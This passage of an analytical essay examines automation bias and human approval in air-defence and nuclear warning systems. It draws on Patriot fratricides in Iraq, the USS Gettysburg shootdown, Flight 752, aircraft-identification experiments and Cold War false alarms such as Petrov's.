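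Vane asked the researchers how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at watching a screen for hours when almost nothing happens, but lapses of attention explain little about the Tornado shootdown, since the crew reacted within about a minute. A more alert crew with the same beliefs might have fired sooner. Inattention is more relevant to the F/A-18 shootdown, if CNA is right that the operator had not followed the information on the two jets before the alarm.

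### The dispute over causes

Hawley argues that operators trusted the system too much, but he places most of the responsibility on people who made decisions years earlier. His 2011 article in Armed Forces Journal, *Not by widgets alone*, describes "undisciplined automation", in which designers automate every function they can and leave people the rest.

The sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" offers a more pessimistic explanation. Perrow argued that some systems are so complex that their parts interact in ways nobody foresees, and so tightly coupled that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. In such systems, he argued, accidents are unavoidable, however careful the operators are. The F/A-18 case fits the theory fairly well, because the standby measure was meant as a precaution but helped to cause the launch.

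Perrow's critics point to "high-reliability organisations", such as the crews of nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks, which have run dangerous technology for years with few accidents by staying wary, learning from small failures and deferring to experienced people. On this view, the Army as an organisation was at fault. Hawley draws on both views, calling the shootdowns normal accidents but also saying that Patriot units did not meet the standard of a high-reliability organisation in 2003 and still did not in 2017.

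Ding thinks both theories start too late, after the equipment has reached the troops. He blames "waterfall" procurement, in which officials write the requirements, a contractor builds the system, and soldiers try it only near the end, when changing the basic design costs too much. Hawley told him that an early Patriot control panel was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings, and that the Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money.

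Some of Ding's best evidence comes from an earlier Patriot failure. In 1991 a Scud hit a US barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers after a Patriot battery failed to intercept it. The battery's computer had been running for so long that a small timing error had grown enough to spoil its tracking. Technical specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the computer on for so long. They could have learned that crews did this if they had been in closer contact with them.

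The theory fits the 2003 incidents less well. *Machine Failing* treats the IFF failures as a defect in Raytheon's technology and traces them to Patriot's development, but the Defense Science Board task force listed identification among the problems that went beyond Patriot. A probable power failure aboard the Tornado and a battery's lack of Mode 1 codes are not obviously faults of software procurement. The British board's criticism of the broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles supports Ding better. If the Army could easily have adapted the software to Iraq's known weapons, Patriot might not have classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile.

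Ding also doubts that more experienced operators could have reduced the risk much, since they had so little time and information. This is a fair point about the Tornado, although the Patriot crew could have waited a little longer before firing. It is less convincing about the false missile tracks, because Alpha Battery's officers studied the data on the other F/A-18 and held fire.

Ding's choice of cases limits what he can conclude from them. Three are accidents involving systems bought in the traditional way, and the one success is flight-planning software that the Air Force developed in close contact with its users. He does not compare these cases with traditionally bought systems that worked safely. He acknowledges that the evidence for the Kabul software comes from only one operation, and that frequent updates without fixed requirements may be unsuitable for nuclear command and control.

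Perrow's theory is the least persuasive explanation of the Tornado's loss, because the Army already knew that Patriot could misclassify aircraft and that IFF often failed. The other explanations are largely compatible. Poor procurement can explain why a defect reached the battlefield, weak organisation why nobody warned the crews, and over-trust why a crew acted on Patriot's misclassification. These explanations differ more in the fixes they imply, several of which the Army has tried.

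### What changed after 2003

According to Hawley, the Air Force still held engagement authority over Patriot in 2017. The Army replaced the practice of keeping launchers on standby with a software setting called Weapon Safe. While the setting is on, according to Armed Forces Journal, an operator must explicitly approve each engagement. Readying a launcher therefore no longer amounts to permission to fire, which directly addresses the error that killed the F/A-18's pilot, but the setting doesn't help an operator who believes a false label.

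The Army also tried adding a Fire Coordination Center to the battalion command post to give crews more information. The centre would take over the firing decision from the two soldiers in each battery's control van. Hawley likened it to the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because one man's mistaken label spread through the combat information centre on the Vincennes.

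Trainers began to include situations like those of 2003 and to teach crews how to question the computer's classifications. Hawley considers the Army's admission that the system can be wrong perhaps the most important change. But he found that courses were only slightly longer than before, and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became expert. His team demonstrated training in which soldiers practiced hard cases repeatedly with expert instructors. Units could then buy the equipment for it, but the Army did little to change how it taught.

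The first major software release after the war, Post-Deployment Build 6, was meant to correct many of the faults seen in Iraq. Hawley reported that when the Army tested it with soldiers, simulated fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". The soldiers had not reached the required standard before the test began, so nobody could tell how much of the trouble came from the software rather than the crew. Hawley's team came under heavy pressure to support the release anyway.

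Later reports from the Pentagon's test office repeat the finding about training:

- In fiscal year 2010, DOT&E found that Patriot's complexity had "exceeded the current operator capabilities and training".
- In 2013, DOT&E judged that training still did not prepare operators for complex engagements. The Army had transferred many of the test unit's experienced operators just before the trial.
- In 2017, DOT&E reported that Patriot had hit all five targets in the flight tests of Build 8, which was supposed to reduce false tracks and improve IFF. Training remained inadequate.
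- In 2018, DOT&E concluded that Build 8 was at least as effective as its predecessor. The old training problems continued, and the testers had found new ones in how people and the system worked together.

This record suggests that Ding gives too little weight to the Army as an organisation. Better procurement would not have stopped the Army from transferring skilled operators. But the new problems of 2018 support him, because they appeared in software designed long after the lessons of 2003 were available.

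Even after these tests, the public still knows little about how often Patriot mislabels what it tracks. Shooting at five targets measures how well Patriot hits real threats, which was not its main weakness in Iraq. The test office had recommended trying Patriot in large exercises with many types of aircraft, but in 2017 it still listed that recommendation as unfulfilled. It also still wanted a flight test against an anti-radiation missile target, the type of missile Patriot had mistaken the Tornado for.

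As one remedy, the Defense Science Board task force expected Patriot to develop by about 2015 into MEADS, a new system with radars covering all directions and much better links to other forces. But the Pentagon decided not to field MEADS and ended its part in developing it in 2013. The Army has since developed another all-round radar, LTAMDS, which shares its data through a common command network. DOT&E completed an assessment of the radar in April 2025, but the results are classified.

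### When people are too slow

Hawley would leave some decisions to automation. In *The Human Side of Automation* (2005), Hawley, Mares and Giammanco argued that modern threats approach too fast for crews to manage without it. In 2017 Hawley accepted that a saturation attack, in which many ballistic missiles arrive at once, requires a largely automatic system. Operators who insisted on checking each track would be overwhelmed, and trusting the system too little could then cause as many deaths as trusting it too much.

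The base-rate formula supports his concession. If 50 missiles arrive while 50 friendly aircraft are in the area, a computer with the same 0.1% false-label rate would produce 50 correct labels and, on average, 0.05 false ones. About one label in 1,000 would be wrong, compared with 82% in the earlier example. Checking each label would prevent very few mistakes and might let missiles through.

How much a crew should trust a given label would therefore depend heavily on what else was in the sky. The task force expected this judgment to be harder in future wars, with Patriot defending against missiles and aircraft at the same time. A crew might then need to let the computer fire at a salvo of ballistic missiles while checking every supposed anti-radiation missile by hand.

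## Evidence from other incidents and from experiments

The base-rate formula gives how sceptical a crew should be of a hostile label. Measuring how sceptical crews actually are requires knowing how many wrong labels they have rejected, and accident records include very few such rejections.

### The selection problem

If a system needs a person's approval to fire, a person will have approved every wrongful firing, however good the crew. A famous case in which someone approved the shot is therefore poor evidence against requiring human approval, since the case would not be famous if that person had refused.

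Very different crews could produce the same three losses, as these invented numbers show:

| Wrong assessments | Share that people approve | Wrongful firings |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 3 |
| 30 | 10% | 3 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3 |

Riggs described hundreds of false missile tracks in Iraq. This count is rough, but it is a rare record of wrong labels that mostly did not lead to a launch. Other near misses are known only because a loss at the same place and time led to an inquiry.

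Accidents are still good evidence of how a check can fail. Comparing two crews with similar information, such as those of the Vincennes and the Sides, can also show that it was possible to reject the wrong label. An experiment is the easiest way to measure how often people reject wrong labels.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Its crew mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles launched by the Houthis, the Iranian-backed group in Yemen that had attacked the carrier's strike group that night. The first missile destroyed a jet just after its two crew members ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), an account of the Navy's 152-page investigation, adds that the cruiser also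 targeted a third jet but did not fire. The public might never have heard about the second and third jets if the first had not been lost.

The returning jets appeared on the cruiser's screens as unknown. Two systems that should have marked them as friendly, IFF and Link 16, had been unreliable for weeks. Investigators quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* listed out-of-date IFF replies, missing replies in Mode 5 (the successor to Mode 4), and replies that the ship's system failed to match with tracks from other sensors. Link 16, a data network over which aircraft report their own positions, had failed for about three hours that evening but was working again roughly two hours before the shooting. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before firing.

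The ship's IFF faults were known, but a new watch had just taken over in the combat centre, and according to The Washington Times (2025), the new operators did not know that the IFF was malfunctioning. Such a fault makes a missing reply weaker evidence of a missile. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that one unidentified object in ten is a missile, the rest are friendly jets, and missiles never reply. If IFF works and only 2% of friendly jets fail to reply, an object that does not reply has an 85% chance of being a missile. If a fault stops half the friendly jets' replies from appearing, the chance is only 18%. A crew could therefore reason sensibly from a missing reply and still be badly wrong because nobody had told them about the fault.

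The crew also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, which would have made any unknown track look more dangerous. Investigators described "expectation and false belief" about whether IFF and Link 16 were working. They found that "multiple data points" should have shown the jets were friendly.

The captain decided to fire. Investigators found that he had lost track of the situation, that his team could not help him recover, and that his decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent" (Breaking Defense, *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*). Some of his difficulties had begun earlier. His ship was responsible for the strike group's air defence but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with it, and its crew had not helped plan that day's attack on the Houthis. When the carrier's strike jets switched to defending the group, he was surprised enough to call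 his superiors.

Others in the strike group had better information before the engagement was over. A lawyer on its staff noticed blue tracks, the usual colour for friendly forces, where the display had shown a missile. Someone said over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Yet the battle watch captain took almost five minutes to give the order to cease fire. The two launches were about a minute apart, so a very quick order might have prevented the second.

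The Navy censored much of the report, and public accounts do not establish whether a computer or a sailor first labelled the jets as cruise missiles. It is therefore too early to say that the crew accepted a wrong machine classification, as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did. But Breaking Defense reports that investigators criticised people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. This fits a recognised form of automation bias called an error of omission, in which someone overlooks a problem because the machine does not flag it.

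The Vincennes's crew had a correct civil code and altitude but misread or overlooked them, whereas the Gettysburg's equipment often failed to show that aircraft were friendly. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* pointed out that the Gettysburg had a far more advanced Aegis system and much better links to other sensors. Those links help only if they work or the crew knows when they don't. A Navy officer later told reporters that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet, and the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the incident.

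### The F-15Es lost over Kuwait, 2026

Three US Air Force F-15Es went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, local time, during the American war with Iran. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which could mean a missile battery or a fighter.

Many people first suspected that a Patriot battery had shot down the three U.S. F-15Es. The Wall Street Journal then reported, citing three people familiar with early accounts, that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot them down. TWZ, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*, could not confirm this but thought it fitted the damage to one of the aircraft. AVweb, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, relayed similar reports that a single fighter may have launched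 three missiles while responding to Iranian drones. Central Command had not confirmed either version.

Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, reported that men whom Iranian state television presented as F-5 pilots said in June that their attack on a US base in Kuwait had caused the confusion. The men had an obvious interest in claiming credit.

The best available reports suggest that a fighter was responsible, but do not settle the matter. No published account establishes whether automated classification played a part or, if a Kuwaiti pilot did fire, what the pilot's instruments showed. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) drew a lesson about automated weapons within days, but conceded that the cause might have been software, human error or both. Until the cause is known, the Kuwait losses are not evidence for or against human approval.

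### USS Stark and Flight 752

The Vincennes's captain had a recent example of what could happen to a ship that waited too long. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. An American radar aircraft had reported the plane and the Stark's crew had tracked it, but they delayed warning it by radio and never fired. They left the Phalanx, a gun that can shoot at incoming missiles automatically, on standby. Iraqi aircraft often attacked ships trading with Iran but had not deliberately attacked American warships, so the watch officers had some reason to expect this one to pass.

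Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's Navy investigation into the 1987 attack on the USS Stark found that the rules of engagement allowed the captain to defend his ship, but that he and his officers failed to do so. The Pentagon then made it clearer that captains need not wait for an attacker to fire first. The Vincennes shot down Flight 655 less than fourteen months after the attack on the Stark.

The Stark case is a reason not to judge human control only by the wrongful firings it prevents. Encouraging captains to fire sooner makes them less likely to hold fire against a real attacker, as the Stark did, but more likely to shoot down an airliner like Flight 655. It does not help a crew tell an airliner from a fighter, which would take better information, more time or more skill.

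Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 allows a different comparison, because the unit that shot it down had less automation than an Aegis ship or a Patriot battalion. On 8 January 2020, Iran had just fired ballistic missiles at US forces in Iraq and was expecting retaliation. A Revolutionary Guards air-defence unit using a Tor, a short-range missile system carried on a single vehicle, shot down the airliner minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard.

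According to Iran's Civil Aviation Organization, the crew had moved the vehicle and failed to realign it properly, so its bearings were wrong by more than 100 degrees. An airliner flying away from Tehran's airport therefore seemed to be approaching the city. The operator tried to report the target to a coordination centre, but the message did not get through. He judged the aircraft hostile, fired without permission, and fired again about half a minute later.

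This account comes from the government responsible, which had denied the shootdown for three days. A Canadian government forensic team found no evidence of premeditation, though it blamed Iranian authorities for the decisions and poor procedures that made the mistake possible. If the Iranian account is right, Flight 752 combined two problems from the American cases. A person identified the plane as hostile, as on the Vincennes, and he had lost contact with people who might have corrected him, much like the battery that shot down the Tornado. Unlike the Vincennes's crew, he was also working from wrong measurements, because his own crew had set up the equipment incorrectly.

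Giving the job of identification back to a person therefore does not guarantee that airliners will not be shot down. But the selection problem applies here too, and one accident cannot show whether crews with simpler equipment misidentify aircraft more or less often.

### The comparison between the Army and the Navy

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compared how the Army uses Patriot with how the Navy uses Aegis. They argued that organisations can build a bias into the way people use similar machines. They described the Army's practice as "a bias towards the system" and the Navy's as "a bias towards the human".

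The operators of both Aegis and Patriot can leave identification, and even firing, to the computer. According to Kahn and colleagues, Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, and the crews' rote training reinforced their trust in it. On an Aegis ship, however, several qualified sailors help identify a track, even when the computer could do it.

The evidence for the Navy's scepticism is weaker. It includes a training manual warning that IFF equipment might be faulty and advising crews to send aircraft to investigate a contact that did not reply. But the manual dates from 1991, so it cannot show how the Navy had trained the Vincennes's crew by 1988. It also told crews that if time was short and no correct reply came, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew following that instruction could easily shoot down a friendly jet because of faulty IFF equipment.

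Aegis recorded Flight 655's climb and civil code but did not identify the aircraft as civilian. The CSET report says that it did, and treats the Vincennes shootdown as a case of people failing to trust a machine that was right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeats the claim and presents the shootdown as an example of the harm done by algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. But Aegis gave the crew no such advice to reject. The senior air-warfare officer did rely on people rather than data, so "a bias towards the human" describes him fairly well. It does not describe Rear Admiral Less or Commander Carlson, whose confidence in Aegis made them less likely to question the Vincennes.

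The Gettysburg, also an Aegis cruiser, fits the CSET comparison even less well, because investigators found that people had relied too heavily on the ship's technology. The many sailors involved did not provide much of a check either. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser" among the causes, meaning that subordinates did not challenge a mistaken decision strongly enough.

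The services' different jobs may also explain some of the contrast. Patriot crews concentrate on ballistic missiles, which leave little time for discussion, and a battery's control van holds far fewer people than a cruiser's combat centre. Kahn and colleagues argue persuasively that training and standing orders affect how people use a machine. But a handful of accidents cannot establish a general Navy bias, and which service ran the equipment would have been a poor predictor of how the Gettysburg's crew went wrong.

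### Aircraft-identification experiments

Researchers can avoid the selection problem by deciding in advance how often a machine will be wrong, then recording every answer. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, did this with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, among them the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person completed ten rounds that worked as follows:

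1. The participant saw a picture of an aircraft and had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. The clues were the taper of the wings, the shape of their tips and the shape of the tail.
2. A supposed team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, recommended an answer. The experimenters described this adviser as extensively tested and trained or as still being tested and trained. Whether the advice was right was random.
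3. The participant kept the first answer or changed it.

In one of the nine experimental conditions, no advice arrived and the first answer stood.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. After allowing for other differences, the chance of changing an answer in response to an AI was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, rose to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn concluded that a little knowledge makes people over-reliant and more knowledge corrects this. The estimates for the most knowledgeable people are less certain, because only 25 participants answered both of the study's factual questions about AI correctly.

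Changing an answer is also a poor measure of bias, because good advice should change a wrong answer. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, hardly better than chance, and someone who is guessing has little to lose by following advice.

One result bears on the Vincennes because it suggests that people can defer to a trusted colleague as strongly as to a machine. The well-tested human analyst persuaded people more often than any other adviser, including the well-tested AI. Even people who had done well in practice changed their answers about 24% of the time for that analyst, compared with about 20% for the well-tested AI.

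Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main analysis covered wrong advice from an AI in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer from the picture. After adjusting for sex, age, practice scores and attitudes to AI, they estimated that cadets switched to the wrong answer 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%), compared with 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%) for the comparison group.

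The study also gives lower rates, 3.9% and 9.0%, but these include rounds in which the AI was right. A similar problem affects its claim that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. The totals are so close to the number of easier rounds with AI advice that they must include rounds in which the participant already agreed with the AI. Anyone who started with the right answer and kept it would then count as having rejected the AI's correct advice, so the 45% figure is not good evidence of algorithm aversion.

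The published counts allow a rough estimate of how often a participant's final answer agreed with the AI's, which is a closer measure of approval. The estimate assumes that half the advice was wrong, that first answers were as accurate as in practice, and that nobody changed an answer the AI had supported.

| Group | Correct in practice | Final answer agrees with AI when it is right | Final answer agrees with AI when it is wrong |
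|---|---|---|---|
| West Point cadets | 77% | about 88% | about 31% |
| Comparable public | 52% | about 62% | about 66% |

On these assumptions, the public would have had only nominal control, since they agreed with the AI about equally often whether it was right or wrong. The cadets would have been a useful check, but would still have let through nearly a third of the errors. Most of the difference in the table comes from the cadets' greater skill at recognising the aircraft. The figures are approximate, because the practice rounds had no time limit and showed the aircraft unobscured.

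The cadets also responded to information about reliability. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the experimenters described the adviser as well tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still being tested. The public's rates were almost equal, at 11.7% and 11.4%. The Gettysburg's operators might have responded similarly to a warning about their IFF.

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the cadets' advantage, but acknowledge that their study cannot prove it. The cadets volunteered in exchange for a little course credit, and they took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. The academy also selects its students. A fairer test would randomly assign similar cadets to receive the training or not.

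The results are harder to apply to air-defence crews. The participants were cadets in an introductory international relations course, not Patriot operators, and none of them faced a missile if they waited too long. They worked alone, without a shouting petty officer or an impatient commander. Most importantly, they could check the AI's answer against the picture, while the crew that shot down the Tornado had no comparable evidence.

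The AI in these experiments was also wrong about half the time, whereas a weapon system may be right so consistently that its operators stop checking it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. A trained crew might do better than the cadets because of its skill, or worse because its system had rarely been wrong. The live drone exercises that Fogarty proposed after the Vincennes shootdown would be a better test if the system's errors were rare and the crew did not know when to expect them.

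## How people handled false alarms of nuclear attack

False alarms have given staff at nuclear warning centres something like an unplanned test. Several times, a computer or radar reported a possible attack to people who had minutes to judge it, and each time somebody rejected the report before anyone ordered a launch. In *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, Kania (2018) contrasted the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, the best known of these people, with the crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries, who she thought had trusted their systems too much. She was wrong about the Vincennes, because Aegis never identified the airliner as a fighter, but the contrast with the Patriot crews is worth examining.

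In 1980 the United States had four command posts that assessed reports of nuclear attack. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command in Colorado, received data from every warning sensor. It sent its analysis to the Pentagon's command centre, a reserve centre in Maryland, and the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Those three also received data directly from the satellites and from the main radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles.

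Duty officers responded to a doubtful signal with a conference call, starting with a missile display conference. A threat assessment conference brought in senior commanders and started steps to protect the forces, and a missile attack conference would have brought in the president. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 147 display conferences about possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980, besides 3,703 routine ones. There were four threat assessment conferences in the same period. Nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference.

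### Test data on live screens, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America. The Pentagon told reporters that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. The documents in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) suggest instead that NORAD was testing software that simulated a Soviet attack, and that the simulation somehow passed into the live warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the fault.

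The same missiles appeared on the screens at SAC and the Pentagon. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board. The alarm escalated to a threat assessment conference. According to the National Security Archive, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that no attack was under way.

NORAD officers told Senator Hart the following month that they had seen "a very high probability" of a false alarm almost from the start. They had a motive for saying so, since Hart was asking why nobody had told the president. The launch of aircraft suggests they were less confident, though it could have been a precaution.

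The best-known story about this alarm is harder to trust. In a 1996 memoir, Robert Gates, a former White House official who later ran the CIA, wrote that William Odom called Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning. Odom, who was Brzezinski's military assistant, reported 250 missiles, then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom phoned again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing.

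Gates's story may well combine events from two or three nights. He blamed exercise tapes, which points to November 1979, but the hour and the missile counts fit 3 June 1980 better. The June alarm began at about 2.26 a.m., SAC's screen showed 200 missiles and then 2,020, and Odom noted afterwards that he had monitored the conference call. Odom had also taken a call at four in the morning on 3 October 1979, when a radar misidentified a falling rocket body as a missile launched off Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) reports that Odom told Brzezinski it made him wonder how to use his last four or five minutes.

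In January 1978 the commander of a Soviet radar site in the Far East ran the combat computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reports that this set off an alarm of an attack from China, which reached the General Staff. Officers at an intermediate command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed missiles were due to land.

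### The faulty chip, June 1980

The June 1980 alarms are better documented. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described them to President Carter within days in a memo, *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980). NORAD constantly checked its lines to the other command posts by sending a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip in the machine that composed these messages began replacing zeros with twos at random.

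| Time after first display, 3 June | SAC headquarters | Pentagon command centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 submarine-launched missiles, soon 200 | Nothing |
| Under 2 minutes | Duty controller orders bomber crews to start engines | Nothing |
| 2–6 minutes | Screen clears; crews stop engines but stay aboard | Nothing |
| 6 minutes | 2,020 intercontinental missiles | Nothing |
| 12 minutes | – | 200 submarine-launched missiles |
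| Soon after | – | 220 intercontinental missiles, all shown as having already hit |
| 32 minutes | – | Threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 minutes | Alert ends | – |

NORAD's screens received their data by another route and showed no missiles, but its staff could not see what their equipment was sending to everyone else. Air Force staff told Hart and Goldwater that all the command posts had recognised the error within minutes, because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and they differed from post to post. Officers at the Pentagon also had good reason to doubt that 220 missiles had landed, since the building was undamaged.

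The human check at SAC had little effect. Its staff called NORAD and learned that there was no sign of a launch, but the duty controller still alerted the bombers because his instructions required it on any indication of attack. The order was easy to reverse, and no bomber moved.

Hart and Goldwater report that the Pentagon's duty officer convened the threat assessment conference to end the incident, when everyone already believed the data were wrong. But such a conference triggered other procedures. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander confirmed there was no threat, and it stayed up for several hours. Carter was not involved. He saw a fact sheet about the alarm two days later, according to a covering note by Brzezinski (1980).

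On 6 June NORAD was running the same equipment to find the fault when the error returned. Screens showed 2,000 missiles at SAC, 6 at the Pentagon and 2,020 at the reserve centre. A software change made after the first alarm did not catch the error. SAC's crews started their engines again, although their commanders had known for three days that the system could produce such numbers. This time the alarm went no higher than a display conference, and NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the displays. SAC still took 17 minutes to end its alert. It later told duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's figures with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

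### What Petrov decided

Accounts of Petrov's decision depend much more on memory. Podvig warns that hardly any documents on Soviet false alarms are available, so historians rely on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Petrov was in charge of the control centre for the Soviet early-warning satellites. A computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, and within minutes it had reported five. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and found no fault, but operators looking at the satellite's visual picture could not confirm a launch. Petrov told the higher command centre that the alarm was false.

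Sunlight probably caused the false alarm. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, calculated that the satellite, a missile field in Montana and the sun were in line at that moment. High clouds could then have reflected enough infrared light to resemble a rocket's exhaust. A Soviet commission reportedly blamed software that mishandled difficult lighting.

The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, an interview published 30 years after the false alarm, states that Petrov decided not to report the launches and that Soviet protocol called for retaliation. Both claims are doubtful. Petrov told The Washington Post in 1999 that the alert had already gone automatically to the General Staff. His remarks are reprinted in *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, published with Forden, Podvig and Postol (2001). He was deciding whether to endorse a warning that his superiors already had.

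He made that judgment in less than five minutes. The Times of Israel's *32 years ago, this man saved the world* quotes a later Associated Press interview in which he said he had been "only 50/50", and adds that the lack of radar confirmation influenced him. But Forden and colleagues put the warning time from Soviet ground radars at up to 15 minutes, compared with perhaps 30 from the satellites, so the radars would have detected nothing in the first five minutes of a real attack either.

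The visual check may have been weak too. Podvig treats the lack of visual confirmation as evidence against a launch, but Chatham House attributes it to poor weather. Petrov's better reasons were that the system reported only a few missiles and was new and unreliable. His memory of these reasons may be inaccurate, since he gave them many years later and the Vincennes crew's memories differed from the tapes within weeks.

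Podvig also doubts that Petrov prevented a war, because three higher command centres would have assessed the alarm before the political leadership acted on it. The leadership could then have issued a "preliminary command", which made it technically possible to transmit a launch order, but they would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before giving the order. The retired general Vladimir Dvorkin told the Associated Press that the leadership would have waited too, but for radar confirmation.

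Podvig appears to have changed his view. In 2000, he and his co-authors called the incident "all but disastrous" and admitted that the launch arrangements were unclear. His later account is more convincing than the popular one because it covers each step between an alarm and a launch, but it describes how the Soviet system was supposed to work. If Petrov had confirmed the attack and his superiors had believed him, a preliminary command would have removed one barrier to a launch during a very tense autumn.

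### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. It was much larger than earlier rockets from the site and climbed to about 1,500 kilometres on a course towards the North Pole. Officers at Russia's Olenegorsk radar station saw what looked like a four-stage missile. The rocket's altitude and range resembled those of the American submarine-launched Trident missile, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022).

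The radar had detected a real rocket, so the officers had to work out what it was, as the Vincennes crew had with Flight 655. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators.

The alarm reached a command centre in Moscow, but it is unclear whether it reached President Boris Yeltsin in time for him to decide anything. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear briefcase", a terminal through which leaders can issue the preliminary command. Smithsonian Magazine calls this the only known activation of such a briefcase in response to a possible attack. Podvig thinks the activation probably did not happen. No knowledgeable, disinterested source has confirmed it, and some evidence suggests that someone demonstrated the terminal to Yeltsin the day after the launch.

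A former CIA official called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) contrasts that claim with reports from several sources that officials in Moscow quickly recognised the mistake. The rocket was flying away from Russia and fell into the sea after 24 minutes. If Podvig is right, officers whose names are not public dismissed the alarm, and the case is poor evidence of how a president would judge one.

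### Why staff could reject the warnings

In June 1980 the most useful evidence came from the sensors. Satellites detect heat and radars detect objects, so a single fault or natural event is unlikely to cause false readings in both. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no second type of sensor to check against, and the two batteries whose readings agreed about the F/A-18 used the same kind of radar and the same software.

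Some of the other clues in June 1980 were accidental. If the chip had put the same twos into every message, three command posts would have seemed to confirm one another. In November 1979 the staff had no odd or conflicting numbers to alert them, because the simulation imitated a real attack and appeared on several screens at once. Their best evidence was probably that the sensors had detected nothing.

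Petrov relied more on his idea of what an attack would look like. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) reports that his training had taught him to expect hundreds of missiles. Checking a warning against that expectation is a good test only if the enemy attacks as expected. A real strike by five missiles might have looked to him like a malfunction.

Staff also had reason to think an attack unlikely before seeing any data. When real attacks are rare, most warnings will be false, as with Patriot's hostile labels. Podvig writes that Soviet officers expected a nuclear war to follow a long crisis or a conventional war, which made it easier to dismiss a sudden alarm. Even in 1983, when Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack, Petrov thought one improbable. This doubt would be weakest in an acute crisis, when a mistake would also be most dangerous. It might not disappear,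 though, since false warnings involving NORAD during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 did not lead to war.

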